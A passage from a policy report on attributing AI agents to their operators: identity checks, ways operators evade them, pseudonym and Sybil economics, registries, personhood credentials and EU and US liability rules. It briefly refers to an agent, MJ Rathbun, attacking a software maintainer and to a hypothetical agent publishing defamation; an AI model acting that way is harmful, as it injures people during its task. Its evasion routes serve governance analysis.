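Firms told about the rules were no more likely to follow them, but offering to pay extra sharply reduced requests for certified documents. Firms were less likely to reply to a customer who seemed corrupt, but those that did reply asked that customer for certified documents less often than they asked the low-risk customer. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that one group, firms in tax havens, did respond to mentions of international law. These firms also complied more than firms in rich countries. In the United States, 274 of 660 replies offered a company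 without asking for any identification.

The researchers repeated the experiment a decade later, after many governments had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Response | Share of requests, 2010–11 | Share of requests, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Company offered, certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
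| Company offered, uncertified ID required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Company offered, no ID required | 8.7% | 10% |

The researchers are cautious about the apparent decline because the two rounds used different lists of firms and the industry had changed. The figures still show no improvement. Several countries had meanwhile created public registers of beneficial owners, but they don't verify the entries. The British register listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven". A public register of AI operators could also fill with false names if nobody checked them.

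Countries with stricter rules in 2010 tended to have better practice. Findley and colleagues call the relationship relatively strong, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation between countries. Still, *Global Shell Games* reports that several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records of asking for documents. It recommends licensing and auditing the firms, and penalizing those that don't comply.

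The experiment does not measure how well an AI developer's checks would work. The researchers never bought a company, so they couldn't test whether a forged passport would be accepted or whether a bank would later refuse the company an account. Anthropic's checks, which require an original document and often a live selfie, are also harder to skip than an emailed request. But an AI developer, like a seller of shell companies, earns money from the customers it accepts. Researchers in the same project also asked banks to open accounts for shell companies, and found the banks similarly insensitive to risk.

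A customer who wants to stay hidden needs only one careless provider. If 8.7% of approaches produce an offer without ID, and each approach is independent, the chance of at least one such offer after *n* approaches is:

1 − (1 − 0.087)ⁿ

This comes to about 63% after 11 approaches and 90% after 25. Voluntary checks by three or four large AI developers would therefore do little to identify a determined operator if a dozen smaller companies offered adequate models without asking for ID.

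### Three ways around the checks

An operator can spread an agent's work over several companies, avoid those companies altogether, or use an identity that belongs to somebody else.

| Checkpoint | Work spread over several providers | Open-weight model at home | Bought account or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Each provider has a name but only part of the history | No customer to check | The file has the seller's name |
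| Model provider | Each provider has a name but only part of the history | No customer to check | The file has the seller's name until the provider repeats the check |
| Payment network | Each purchase leads to a cardholder | Each purchase leads to a cardholder | Depends on whose card pays |
| vLEI mandate | One mandate can cover all the work | Works wherever services require it | A stolen or sold key works until somebody revokes it |

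MJ Rathbun's operator used several model providers. If they had all verified their customers, any one of them could have supplied the operator's name, but an investigator would still have had to work out which companies to ask. Resellers make this harder because a model provider may know only the company that resells its service. The Commerce Department found the same problem with foreign resellers of cloud servers.

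An operator with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model and run both it and the harness at home, so no cloud or model provider has a customer to identify. The agent still needs an internet connection and accounts on the sites where it acts. Those sites could check the operator's identity, but GitHub or a blog host has less reason than a bank to ask for a passport.

Someone can pass an identity check and then sell the account. Criminals already pay people for the use of their bank accounts. A physical passkey does not prevent this, since the seller can post it to the buyer. Repeated selfie checks are harder to get around, but the buyer can pay the seller to take those too. Even so, the original check gives investigators a real person to question, which Shambaugh did not have.

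An honest sale can mislead them as well. When Tomas took over the computer in September, the model provider still had Rosa's name on file. A bank would be more likely to notice, because Tomas would want the shop's income paid to him. The vLEI handles this case best if a company owns the shop and Tomas buys the company. The LEI would stay the same, but the company would revoke Rosa's role credential and issue one to Tomas, who would then sign a new mandate for Finch. The dates of those credentials would help show who was in charge when an order went out. For the second shop, Tomas could issue the copied agent a separate mandate tied to its own key.

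### High-stakes checks or general registration?

Governments could require identity checks only when an agent can do serious damage, such as when it moves large sums, buys on credit or uses a model that is good at hacking. They could instead require every operator to register before running an agent that deals with other people.

Limiting identity checks to high-stakes points concentrates effort where there is most to lose. Banks and card networks already do much of this checking, and a customer who wants credit or a restricted model has a reason to cooperate. People can still use an agent to sort their email without showing a passport, which matters because hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. The experience with shell companies is also a reason to prefer a small number of well-supervised checkpoints. A regulator can audit a few dozen banks and AI developers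 much more easily than every website an agent might visit.

However, nobody can reliably say in advance which uses are high-stakes. The attack on Shambaugh began with a small pull request from an agent that was supposed to fix bugs. By the time a harmless-looking use causes harm, it is too late to collect the operator's ID. Many small actions can also add up to harm, as when four accounts flooded Moltbook with comments.

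General registration would address this by collecting a verified name before anyone knew whether it would be needed. If every provider had to apply the same rule, operators could no longer avoid it by choosing a provider that didn't ask for a name. Registration would also help honest newcomers, because the wholesaler could trust an unfamiliar shop's agent a little more if it knew that a real person was responsible for it.

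General registration has the same weakness as the agent registries. Operators who want to avoid being identified can download a model, buy an account or register under a shell company's name, while everyone else still has to go through the checks. Even governments have not yet done this for their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that the government had no unified identity system for agents across its agencies. His office has far more control over those agencies than a public registry would have over people running agents at home.

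On present evidence, checks at high-stakes points are a better choice than general registration. They are easier to audit, and they can work even against an operator who runs a model at home, because that operator still needs a bank to move money. General registration would become more attractive if services could reliably recognise unregistered agents. With the narrower checks, some harmful agents will have operators whom nobody can identify, and MJ Rathbun would probably have been one of those agents.

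## What does pseudonymity cost, and what would ending it cost?

Even with identity checks at banks and large AI developers, many agents will have operators whom nobody can name. People deciding whether to deal with these agents can often see only a pseudonym, a lasting identifier that doesn't reveal the person or organisation behind it. If Finch has paid every bill under one pseudonym for a year, the wholesaler may not need to know who owns it. But an operator with a bad record can drop a pseudonym and register another, which affects how everyone treats newcomers.

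### A game with free new names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how easily replaced pseudonyms affect a community of strangers. Players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 unit each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 units, and the cooperator loses 1. In every round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each identifier has done, but not who is using it.

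If players can't change identifiers, a simple rule keeps them cooperating: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 unit now but loses 2 in the next round. If new identifiers are free, the rule no longer works, because a player can cheat, return as a newcomer and have others cooperate with them again.

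Players could instead agree that a single act of cheating ends all cooperation. In theory this threat would keep everybody honest. In a large group, however, somebody would eventually cheat, by mistake or out of malice, and cooperation would collapse.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". They must cooperate, even though veterans sometimes cheat them, before others treat them as veterans. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to start again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick describe similar customs on the early internet. A seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded Magic cards, the one without a reputation had to send a card first.

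The dues reduce the players' total payoff even when everyone follows the rules, because a newcomer loses 2 units each time a veteran cheats them and the veteran gains only 1. By Friedman and Resnick's formulas, if players stay for ten rounds on average, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make name changes unprofitable. The average player then gets about 95% of what full cooperation would bring. If players stay for only four rounds on average, the loss rises from about 5% to 14%, which suggests that dues would work less well in markets full of short-lived agents.

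Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers. This distrust is therefore a lasting consequence of letting members change names freely, and a community cannot simply decide to drop it.

### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

One remedy is to charge a fee for each new identifier so that everyone can trust newcomers, but the right amount is hard to choose. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich players who mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor players do. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the fee would have to exceed 100 units to stop rich players from cheating repeatedly. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 units in total, and so would stay away.

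They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one identifier for a particular community or market, which they call an arena. With a technique called a *blind signature*, the intermediary can do this without learning which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A player writes a new identifier on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper. In practice, the identifier is the public half of a new key pair.
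2. She signs the outside with her real identity and sends the envelope to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has not already had an identifier for this arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the sheet inside.
4. She opens the envelope and shows other players the signed identifier.

The intermediary knows that a player has an identifier but has never seen the identifier itself. She should still wait before using it, because the intermediary could otherwise guess from the timing which one is hers. Other players can safely distrust anyone without such an identifier, because honest newcomers can get one for almost nothing.

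Somebody also has to decide how wide an arena should be. If it covers every auction site, cheats can't leave their records behind by switching sites, but honest traders can't keep their dealings on different sites separate either. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather not do so under one name.

### A simplified example

The following example is much simpler than Friedman and Resnick's model, and its numbers are invented. An agent can gain *G* by cheating a customer. Everyone finds out, so its operator abandons the name and buys a new one for *c*. The new name earns less than the old one until people trust it, and this costs the operator *d* in total. Cheating does not pay if:

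*c* + *d* > *G*

If *G* is $100 and a new name costs $1, *d* must exceed $99. Every honest newcomer bears that cost too, because nobody can distinguish them from a cheat who has just changed names. With 1,000 honest newcomers, the market imposes more than $99,000 of dues on them. It could instead raise the price of a name, *c*, to $101 and stop distrusting newcomers, but then a hobbyist whose agent would earn $40 would have no reason to join.

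With a once-only identifier, someone who cheats can't buy a replacement at any price and loses all future business in that arena. If that business is worth more than $100, newcomers don't have to pay any dues.

The gain from cheating also tends to grow with success. *Tempting the Agent* points out that a better reputation brings an agent more business and so more to steal. If a wholesaler raises Finch's credit limit from $100 to $5,000 after months of prompt payment, the account becomes more valuable to keep, but also more tempting to abuse.

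### One operator with 100 copies

Copying makes dues less effective because an operator can spread some of the cost over many agents. Suppose $80 of an agent's dues is work that its operator does only once, such as finding out which small jobs earn good ratings. The other $20 is income that each agent gives up while it is new. Replacing one agent's name then costs $101, including the $1 fee, so cheating for $100 doesn't pay.

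An operator with 100 copies does the $80 of work once and uses the results for all of them. Each new name then costs $21.80, so if every copy cheats one customer, the operator makes $7,820. To prevent this, the market would have to raise the part of the dues that each agent pays separately from $20 to just over $98. An honest operator with a single agent would then pay dues of about $178.

Copies can also pay their dues to each other. If dues go to veterans, and half the veterans a new agent meets belong to its own operator, the operator gets half the money back. The dues would then have to exceed $198 to have the same effect as $99 did before. Waiting periods are even weaker, since 100 copies can wait out the same 90 days.

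Posing as many parties in this way is a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why it is so hard to prevent in a network where strangers' computers share work. Without a trusted authority, a participant can learn about the others only from its own tests or from identities it has already accepted, and both methods have serious weaknesses.

- **Testing identities directly.** A participant can set each identity a task that uses up a computer's resources, such as a hard puzzle. But an attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. The tests must also take place simultaneously, or the attacker can reuse one machine for identity after identity.
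- **Relying on vouchers.** If the word of 20 accepted identities is enough to admit another, an attacker who gets 20 accepted can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. He also noted that some systems implicitly depend on such an authority. For example, a system that identifies computers by their network addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses. Drake's proposed registry similarly relies on the makers of security chips to limit how many identities one operator can have.

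### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains in the standard's first few months. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of all those registered there. Most registered agents on all three blockchains were placeholders that lacked a working registration file, a declared service or both.

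The software prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as likely Sybils (multiple identities controlled by one party) if their wallets had received their first money from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged as likely Sybils | Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removing them | Median cost of submitting a rating |
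|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. Other evidence also suggests common control. The largest groups of linked reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent.

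On ERC-8004, a single top rating could lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a cost of a few cents or less. Moltbook's mass registrations had already shown how easily one person could create many agents, and giving them a good reputation on ERC-8004 was nearly as easy. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests tying agents to a human principal so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

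### Defences that don't require a name

Some designs let operators have many pseudonyms but try to make the extra ones useless. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing payments from businesses that the buyer already trusts. A thousand fake customers add little to the rating if no trusted business has ever paid them. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating a common method that recommends whatever similar buyers chose. However, an honest seller with no links to the buyer's network also starts with little or no rating, so the method doesn't remove the disadvantage of being new.

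*AgentValve* (2026) limits the possible loss. Agents decide how much to risk on others, and creating more identities inside a dishonest group doesn't increase the total that honest agents risk on the group. In the simplified example, this caps *G*.

A third approach is to make agents deposit a stake that they lose if they cheat. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, the required stake can be large. Suppose an agent handles $5,000, could steal 60% of it, would earn a 5% fee by staying honest and can replace its name for $50. Without a stake, it makes $2,700 more by stealing than by staying honest, before counting its lost reputation and the cost of doing the job properly. A stake of $2,700 removes that gain, but honest agents must lock up the same sum. Friedman and Resnick add that somebody must have the authority to decide when a participant forfeits a deposit, which is difficult to arrange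 in a market designed to have no one in charge.

These methods protect buyers from fake reputations and large losses. They would have done little for Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him didn't need a good rating or anyone's money.

### What identification would expose

Requiring every agent to give its owner's name would make it much harder for operators to escape their records, but it would also reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong.

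Websites and data brokers already track people from site to site. Flanagan argues that agents could make this worse, because their requests can reveal a person's goals as well as their actions. She contrasts visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link that agent to the same person's other agents, they could also learn about the person's search for cheaper housing or plans for retirement.

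No single company in Flanagan's example needs all of this information. The airline needs to know about the medical condition only if it affects the flight, and it doesn't need to know about the interview. She also notes that a service can check that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. But some proposals for making agents trustworthy would collect more information. For example, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that an agent's profile could include a description of its goal. That might reassure a bank about a large transfer, but it would be intrusive when the agent is searching for a doctor.

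People who expect to be exposed may stop using a service. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity, because members fear the reactions of people they know. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues stress in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that people also have to believe they are anonymous. A dissident who thinks the authorities can trace her agent will be equally cautious whether or not they can.

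Identification also gives power to whoever issues the IDs. An issuer could refuse an ID to a political opponent or hand its records to a government. The danger would be greater if the issuer also had to certify that each agent was safe, because doing that properly might require inspecting the agent's model, instructions and memory. A personal agent's memory could include details of its owner's health, travel and relationships. In a country without independent courts, these records would give the government a powerful means of surveillance.

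One compromise is to require IDs only for agents that businesses and governments run, and to treat personal agents as private unless a court orders otherwise. Businesses already have to register in many countries, and they have more power than the individuals they deal with. But this rule would probably have exempted MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator described it as a social experiment. Operators could also avoid registration by saying their agents were personal, which a service would have trouble checking.

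### A different pseudonym for each service

Hadfield and colleagues propose *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*, which tie an agent to a responsible person or organisation without naming them in every transaction. "Pairwise" means that each identifier belongs to one agent's dealings with one service. For Rosa's agent, the system could work like this:

1. Rosa registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records her as its principal.
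2. When the agent first deals with the wholesaler, the registry gives it a pseudonym for use there. The agent gets a different one for the delivery company.
3. The wholesaler decides how much to check. It can ignore the pseudonym, confirm that it leads to a registration, or ask for part of the agent's profile, such as its spending limit or the model it uses.
4. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can ask the registry to trace the pseudonym. A neutral third party may hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process.

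Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a car's licence plate. Other drivers can write down the number, but only the licensing authority can look up the owner. Their design is more private than a licence plate, because a car shows the same plate everywhere.

A registry could generate the pseudonyms with a hash:

pseudonym = hash(registry's secret, agent's record number, service's name)

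The wholesaler would see the same pseudonym on every visit, so it could keep a history of the agent's orders. The delivery company would see an unrelated pseudonym for the same agent. Neither could calculate the pseudonym the other sees without the registry's secret.

They might still match the two in other ways. If the wholesaler and the delivery company both have the shop's address, they can use it to work out that they have the same customer. The registry can link all the pseudonyms, so a dishonest employee or a thief who copied its database could too. Pairwise pseudonyms therefore protect Rosa from the companies she deals with better than they protect her from the registry.

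The choice of record number also affects attribution. If the registry calculates pseudonyms from the owner's number, both of Tomas's agents will have the same pseudonym at the wholesaler, which won't be able to tell which agent ordered the 400 wheels. If it uses each agent's own number, the wholesaler can tell them apart but can't see that they have the same owner. The registry could supply one pseudonym for the agent and another for its owner, so that the wholesaler could distinguish the agents and still apply a single credit limit to both.

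Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start on their registry using existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. Like the other registries, though, it depends on operators registering under their real names.

### One credential per person

Personhood credentials limit how many identities a person can have, but don't record who uses which. Adler and colleagues' two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can trace how the person uses it, even if issuers and services pool their records.

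First, a person enrols with the issuer, who checks that they are a real person who hasn't already received a credential, perhaps by meeting them or examining a passport. The person then keeps the credential on a phone or another device.

When the person joins a service, the device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential, using a zero-knowledge proof. The device also produces a pseudonym that is always the same for that service and different for every other service. If the person tries to join again, the service recognises the pseudonym and can refuse a second account. This closely resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifier, with each service as its own arena.

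A person could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. The service would learn that a real person is behind the agent, and could suspend that person's pseudonym if the agent misbehaved. An operator with 100 copies would no longer have 100 independent identities. Adler and colleagues give the example of an auction buyer who uses several agents to make low offers and convince the seller that an item is worth little. The auction site could see that the offers came from one person without knowing who it was.

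The limit is looser than one identity per person, because Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that no single organisation controls access. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person could have five accounts. That is still a great improvement on a site where one person can register a million accounts.

People can also sell or lend their credentials, as they can with verified accounts. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI systems. A company that legitimately runs 200 agents has a different problem because it isn't a person. If an employee vouched for all 200, a suspension would follow that employee instead of the company.

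The main weakness for attribution is that nobody can look up the holder. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing an agent's principal requires identifying the principal, and that a personhood credential alone doesn't make this possible. GitHub could have used a credential to ban MJ Rathbun's operator permanently, but Shambaugh would still not have learned the operator's name.

### Who may unmask an owner?

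With pairwise pseudonyms, somebody has to decide when to reveal an agent's owner. Hadfield and colleagues would allow disclosure through due process of law if the agent's actions caused harm. In their outline, they don't specify how serious the harm must be or how much evidence the injured party needs. If the standard were low, a company could abuse the process to learn who wrote a critical review by claiming that the review had harmed it.

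A reasonable request would include the date, evidence of the harm, and a record that ties the harmful act to the pseudonym, such as a signed order. The answer should identify only the owner on that date, not every service where the agent has been active.

Many disputes could end before that point. The registry could forward a complaint to the owner without revealing their name, and the service could suspend the pseudonym if the owner didn't respond. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the operator to come forward, and waited six days. If the pseudonym had been registered, he could have messaged the operator through the registry on the first day and asked for a name only as a last resort.

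The registry could guard against abuse of its own records by encrypting the owners' names and dividing the key among several organisations. If any three of five had to agree to decrypt a name, no single corrupt employee or government agency could unmask an owner. Getting that agreement would take time, and the agent may still be causing harm. The registry could suspend the pseudonym immediately, though, because that doesn't require the owner's name.

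### What a sale does to the link

The same four changes affect ordinary pseudonyms and the two middle designs differently.

| Change | Freely created pseudonym | Pairwise pseudonym with a registered owner | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | The operator can register again and leave the old record behind | The registry can connect the old and new names | The person keeps the same pseudonym at each service |
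| New model | Nothing shows the change | The agent's profile can show it | Nothing shows the change |
| New operator | The buyer gets the record along with the password or key | The registry names the seller until somebody updates it | The buyer should use their own credential, but the seller may lend theirs |
| Copied agent | Each copy can build its own record | The registry can link each copy to the owner | All copies count towards one person's limit |

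A market in names can do good as well as harm. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Tadelis. In one, the chance to sell a name gives an owner who is about to leave a reason to keep behaving well. In the other, less skilled owners buy names from more skilled ones, so a good record becomes a less reliable sign of skill.

ERC-8004 makes such sales easy, because each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, and the buyer has to prove control of a new one. The blockchain records when the token moved and between which addresses, which is more than most account systems reveal about a sale, but it doesn't name either owner. If the seller hands over the private key instead of transferring the token, the blockchain records nothing. The first holder of a token may never have run the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that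 an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had received 6,975 tokens at registration and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses.

When Rosa sells the shop to Tomas, a registry of pairwise pseudonyms could keep the pseudonym Finch uses with the wholesaler and add Tomas to a confidential, dated list of owners. The registry should also tell the wholesaler that control changed on 14 September, without naming either owner. Otherwise the wholesaler would go on extending credit to Tomas because Rosa had paid her bills.

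If Rosa has backed Finch with a personhood credential, she should withdraw it on the day of the sale, and Tomas should vouch for Finch with his own. The wholesaler would then see a new pseudonym and could ask for evidence that it was dealing with the same agent. If Rosa left her credential on the shop's computer, Tomas could keep using it, and a ban for something he did would fall on her. She therefore has a strong reason to remove it, unless he has paid her to leave it there because the wholesaler has already banned him.

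## Who is answerable in law after a rename, a modification or a sale?

A court can't order Finch to pay for anything, because the law does not treat an AI agent as a person. Anyone it harms has to find a person or company answerable for it. A new name, a new model and a new owner affect that search differently, and the rules depend on what the agent does and where.

### Most agents are not high-risk

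The EU's AI Act distinguishes two main roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Rosa was therefore a deployer, but someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby is not.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the general rules for AI systems and models cover them, and the strictest rules apply only to high-risk agents. An agent is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement.

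*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by what they do. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and a customer-service agent if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. Under the AI Act, agents for coding, marketing and research mostly face only transparency rules, and the same is true of Finch, which orders parts and answers email.

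Even for high-risk agents, the main duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so replacing an older agent's model could bring it under the Act.

The transparency rules have largely applied since 2 August 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance on them. If an agent may deal with people, its provider must design it to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the operator is honest, this tells people who authorised the action. But the disclosure is only the agent's own statement, and someone who runs an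 open-source harness could delete the instruction to disclose.

### A new name

Renaming Wren did not change Rosa's legal position, because Article 25 of the Act is about a company's name on a product, not an agent's nickname. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. A staffing agency that buys a recruitment agent and sells it under its own brand takes on the provider's duties, although the two companies can divide those duties differently by contract.

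Product liability law has a similar rule. DataGuidance quotes the EU definition of a manufacturer, which includes anyone who presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on a product. An injured customer can therefore claim against the company named on the product without finding out who wrote the software.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that below that threshold the original developer remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the other company markets the model under its own name.

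### A new model or a new purpose

A company also becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

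*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated the change in the first assessment. By the same reasoning, a provider that had assessed three fallback models in advance could probably switch between them during an outage without making a substantial modification, but a deployer who added a fourth might become the provider.

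The test is harder to apply when several systems work together. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. A planned update to the first system changes its risk scores, and the alarm becomes less reliable even though nobody has changed it. There may have been no substantial modification to either system, so the rule might not make anyone a new provider.

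A change of purpose can make an ordinary system high-risk. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same applies if staff merely ask the chatbot to compare a few candidates. Agents make the question harder still. Suppose three people email the bicycle shop about a job and Finch, which has instructions only to manage the inbox, ranks them for Tomas, although nobody chose to use Finch for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

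When a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the new provider access for testing. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine once they apply. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Six months of logs

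The European Commission's *Article 12* will also require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

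These rules would give an investigator limited help. Article 12 lists in detail what to log only for certain biometric identification systems, and that list includes the people who checked the results. It does not explicitly require other systems to log which instance acted, which model it used or who operated it. It also doesn't require signatures that would reveal later changes to the logs.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If Finch were a high-risk system, the log of an order from mid-April could lawfully be deleted in mid-October, before the dispute over the wheels began. The duty covers only logs under a company's control, so once Rosa had handed over the computer, she could no longer keep the records that might clear her. A seller should therefore keep a copy of the logs or include a right of access to them in the contract.

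### When a modified agent injures someone

The AI Act's fines do not compensate victims, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets them claim compensation for some kinds of harm by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The rules count software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss, so the wholesaler couldn't use them to recover the price of 400 wheels.

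Suppose a shop uses an agent to control the charging of customers' electric-bicycle batteries. A contractor replaces the agent's model without the manufacturer's involvement. The agent then overcharges a battery, which catches fire and injures a customer. According to EUbusiness, the company or person who modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control should be liable. If the new model counts as a substantial modification, the customer could claim against the contractor. The contractor would have a defence if the defect was in a part that the modification did not affect.

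A substantially modified product counts as reaching the market on the date of the modification, so giving a 2025 agent a new model in 2027 could bring it under the directive.

The directive also lets a customer with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep logs. But the customer must already have a defendant, so the rule doesn't help to identify an anonymous one.

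Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A non-profit harness might qualify, but a company that builds that harness into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

### A new owner

Article 25 does not list the sale of a running agent among the events that create a new provider, so if Tomas changes nothing, he replaces Rosa as deployer on the day he takes control.

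General business law determines who owes debts from before the sale, whichever criterion of continuity one applies to the agent. If the shop belongs to a company and Tomas buys its shares, the company still owes the wholesaler for the brakes that Finch ordered in April. If he buys only the shop's assets, including the computer and the agent, the debt usually stays with the seller. American courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debt, the sale was really a merger, the new business merely continues the old one, or the parties meant to cheat creditors.

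Under section 25 of the German Commercial Code, a buyer who continues a business under its old trade name is generally liable for its earlier business debts. The buyer can avoid this by registering and publishing an agreement to the contrary, or by notifying the creditor of it. The rule concerns the trade name of the business, so changing an AI agent's name makes no difference.

Rosa also remains liable for her own wrongdoing. Her contract with Tomas can require him to reimburse her, but it can't stop an injured third party from suing her.

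### "The AI did it" in California

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25, and most claims over an agent's actions depend on state law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could therefore apply to an agent's owners as well as its developers.

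AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the new prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the ordinary rule behind the bill is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of reasonable care.

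If AB 316 applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could not use "the agent decided to do it" as a defence, but the statement "I did not tell it to attack anyone" would still be relevant evidence about fault.

### An agent defames someone a week after a model change

Suppose Ana, who lives in California, runs an agent that researches building projects and publishes posts about them. Her instructions tell it to be fearless and never back down. On 1 October she sells it to Ben, along with its accounts and memory. Ben changes the model on 3 October. On 10 October the agent publishes a false claim that Carla, a local architect, took a bribe.

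To win a defamation case, Carla has to show that the defendant was responsible for publishing a false and damaging statement of fact about her. As a private person, she must also show that the defendant was at least negligent. Ben is the obvious first defendant because he operated the agent that day, but other facts could point to Ana or a developer.

| Fact | Who it points to | Record that could prove it |
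|---|---|---|
| Ben requested or approved the post | Ben | Session log and his messages to the agent |
| Ben let the agent publish unchecked after complaints about its accuracy | Ben | Approval settings and dated complaints |
| The claim was already in the notes that Ana handed over | Ana, if she was careless about it | Copy of the memory from 1 October, with a hash registered that day |
| Ana knew about similar false claims and hid them from Ben | Ana | Earlier complaints and the sale correspondence |
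| Ana kept access and published the post herself | Ana | Login records, or a signature from her old key |
| The new model invented the bribe | Ben, and possibly the model's developer | The model company's record of the request and reply |
| The harness skipped an approval step that Ben had switched on | The harness's developer | Harness version, settings and error log |

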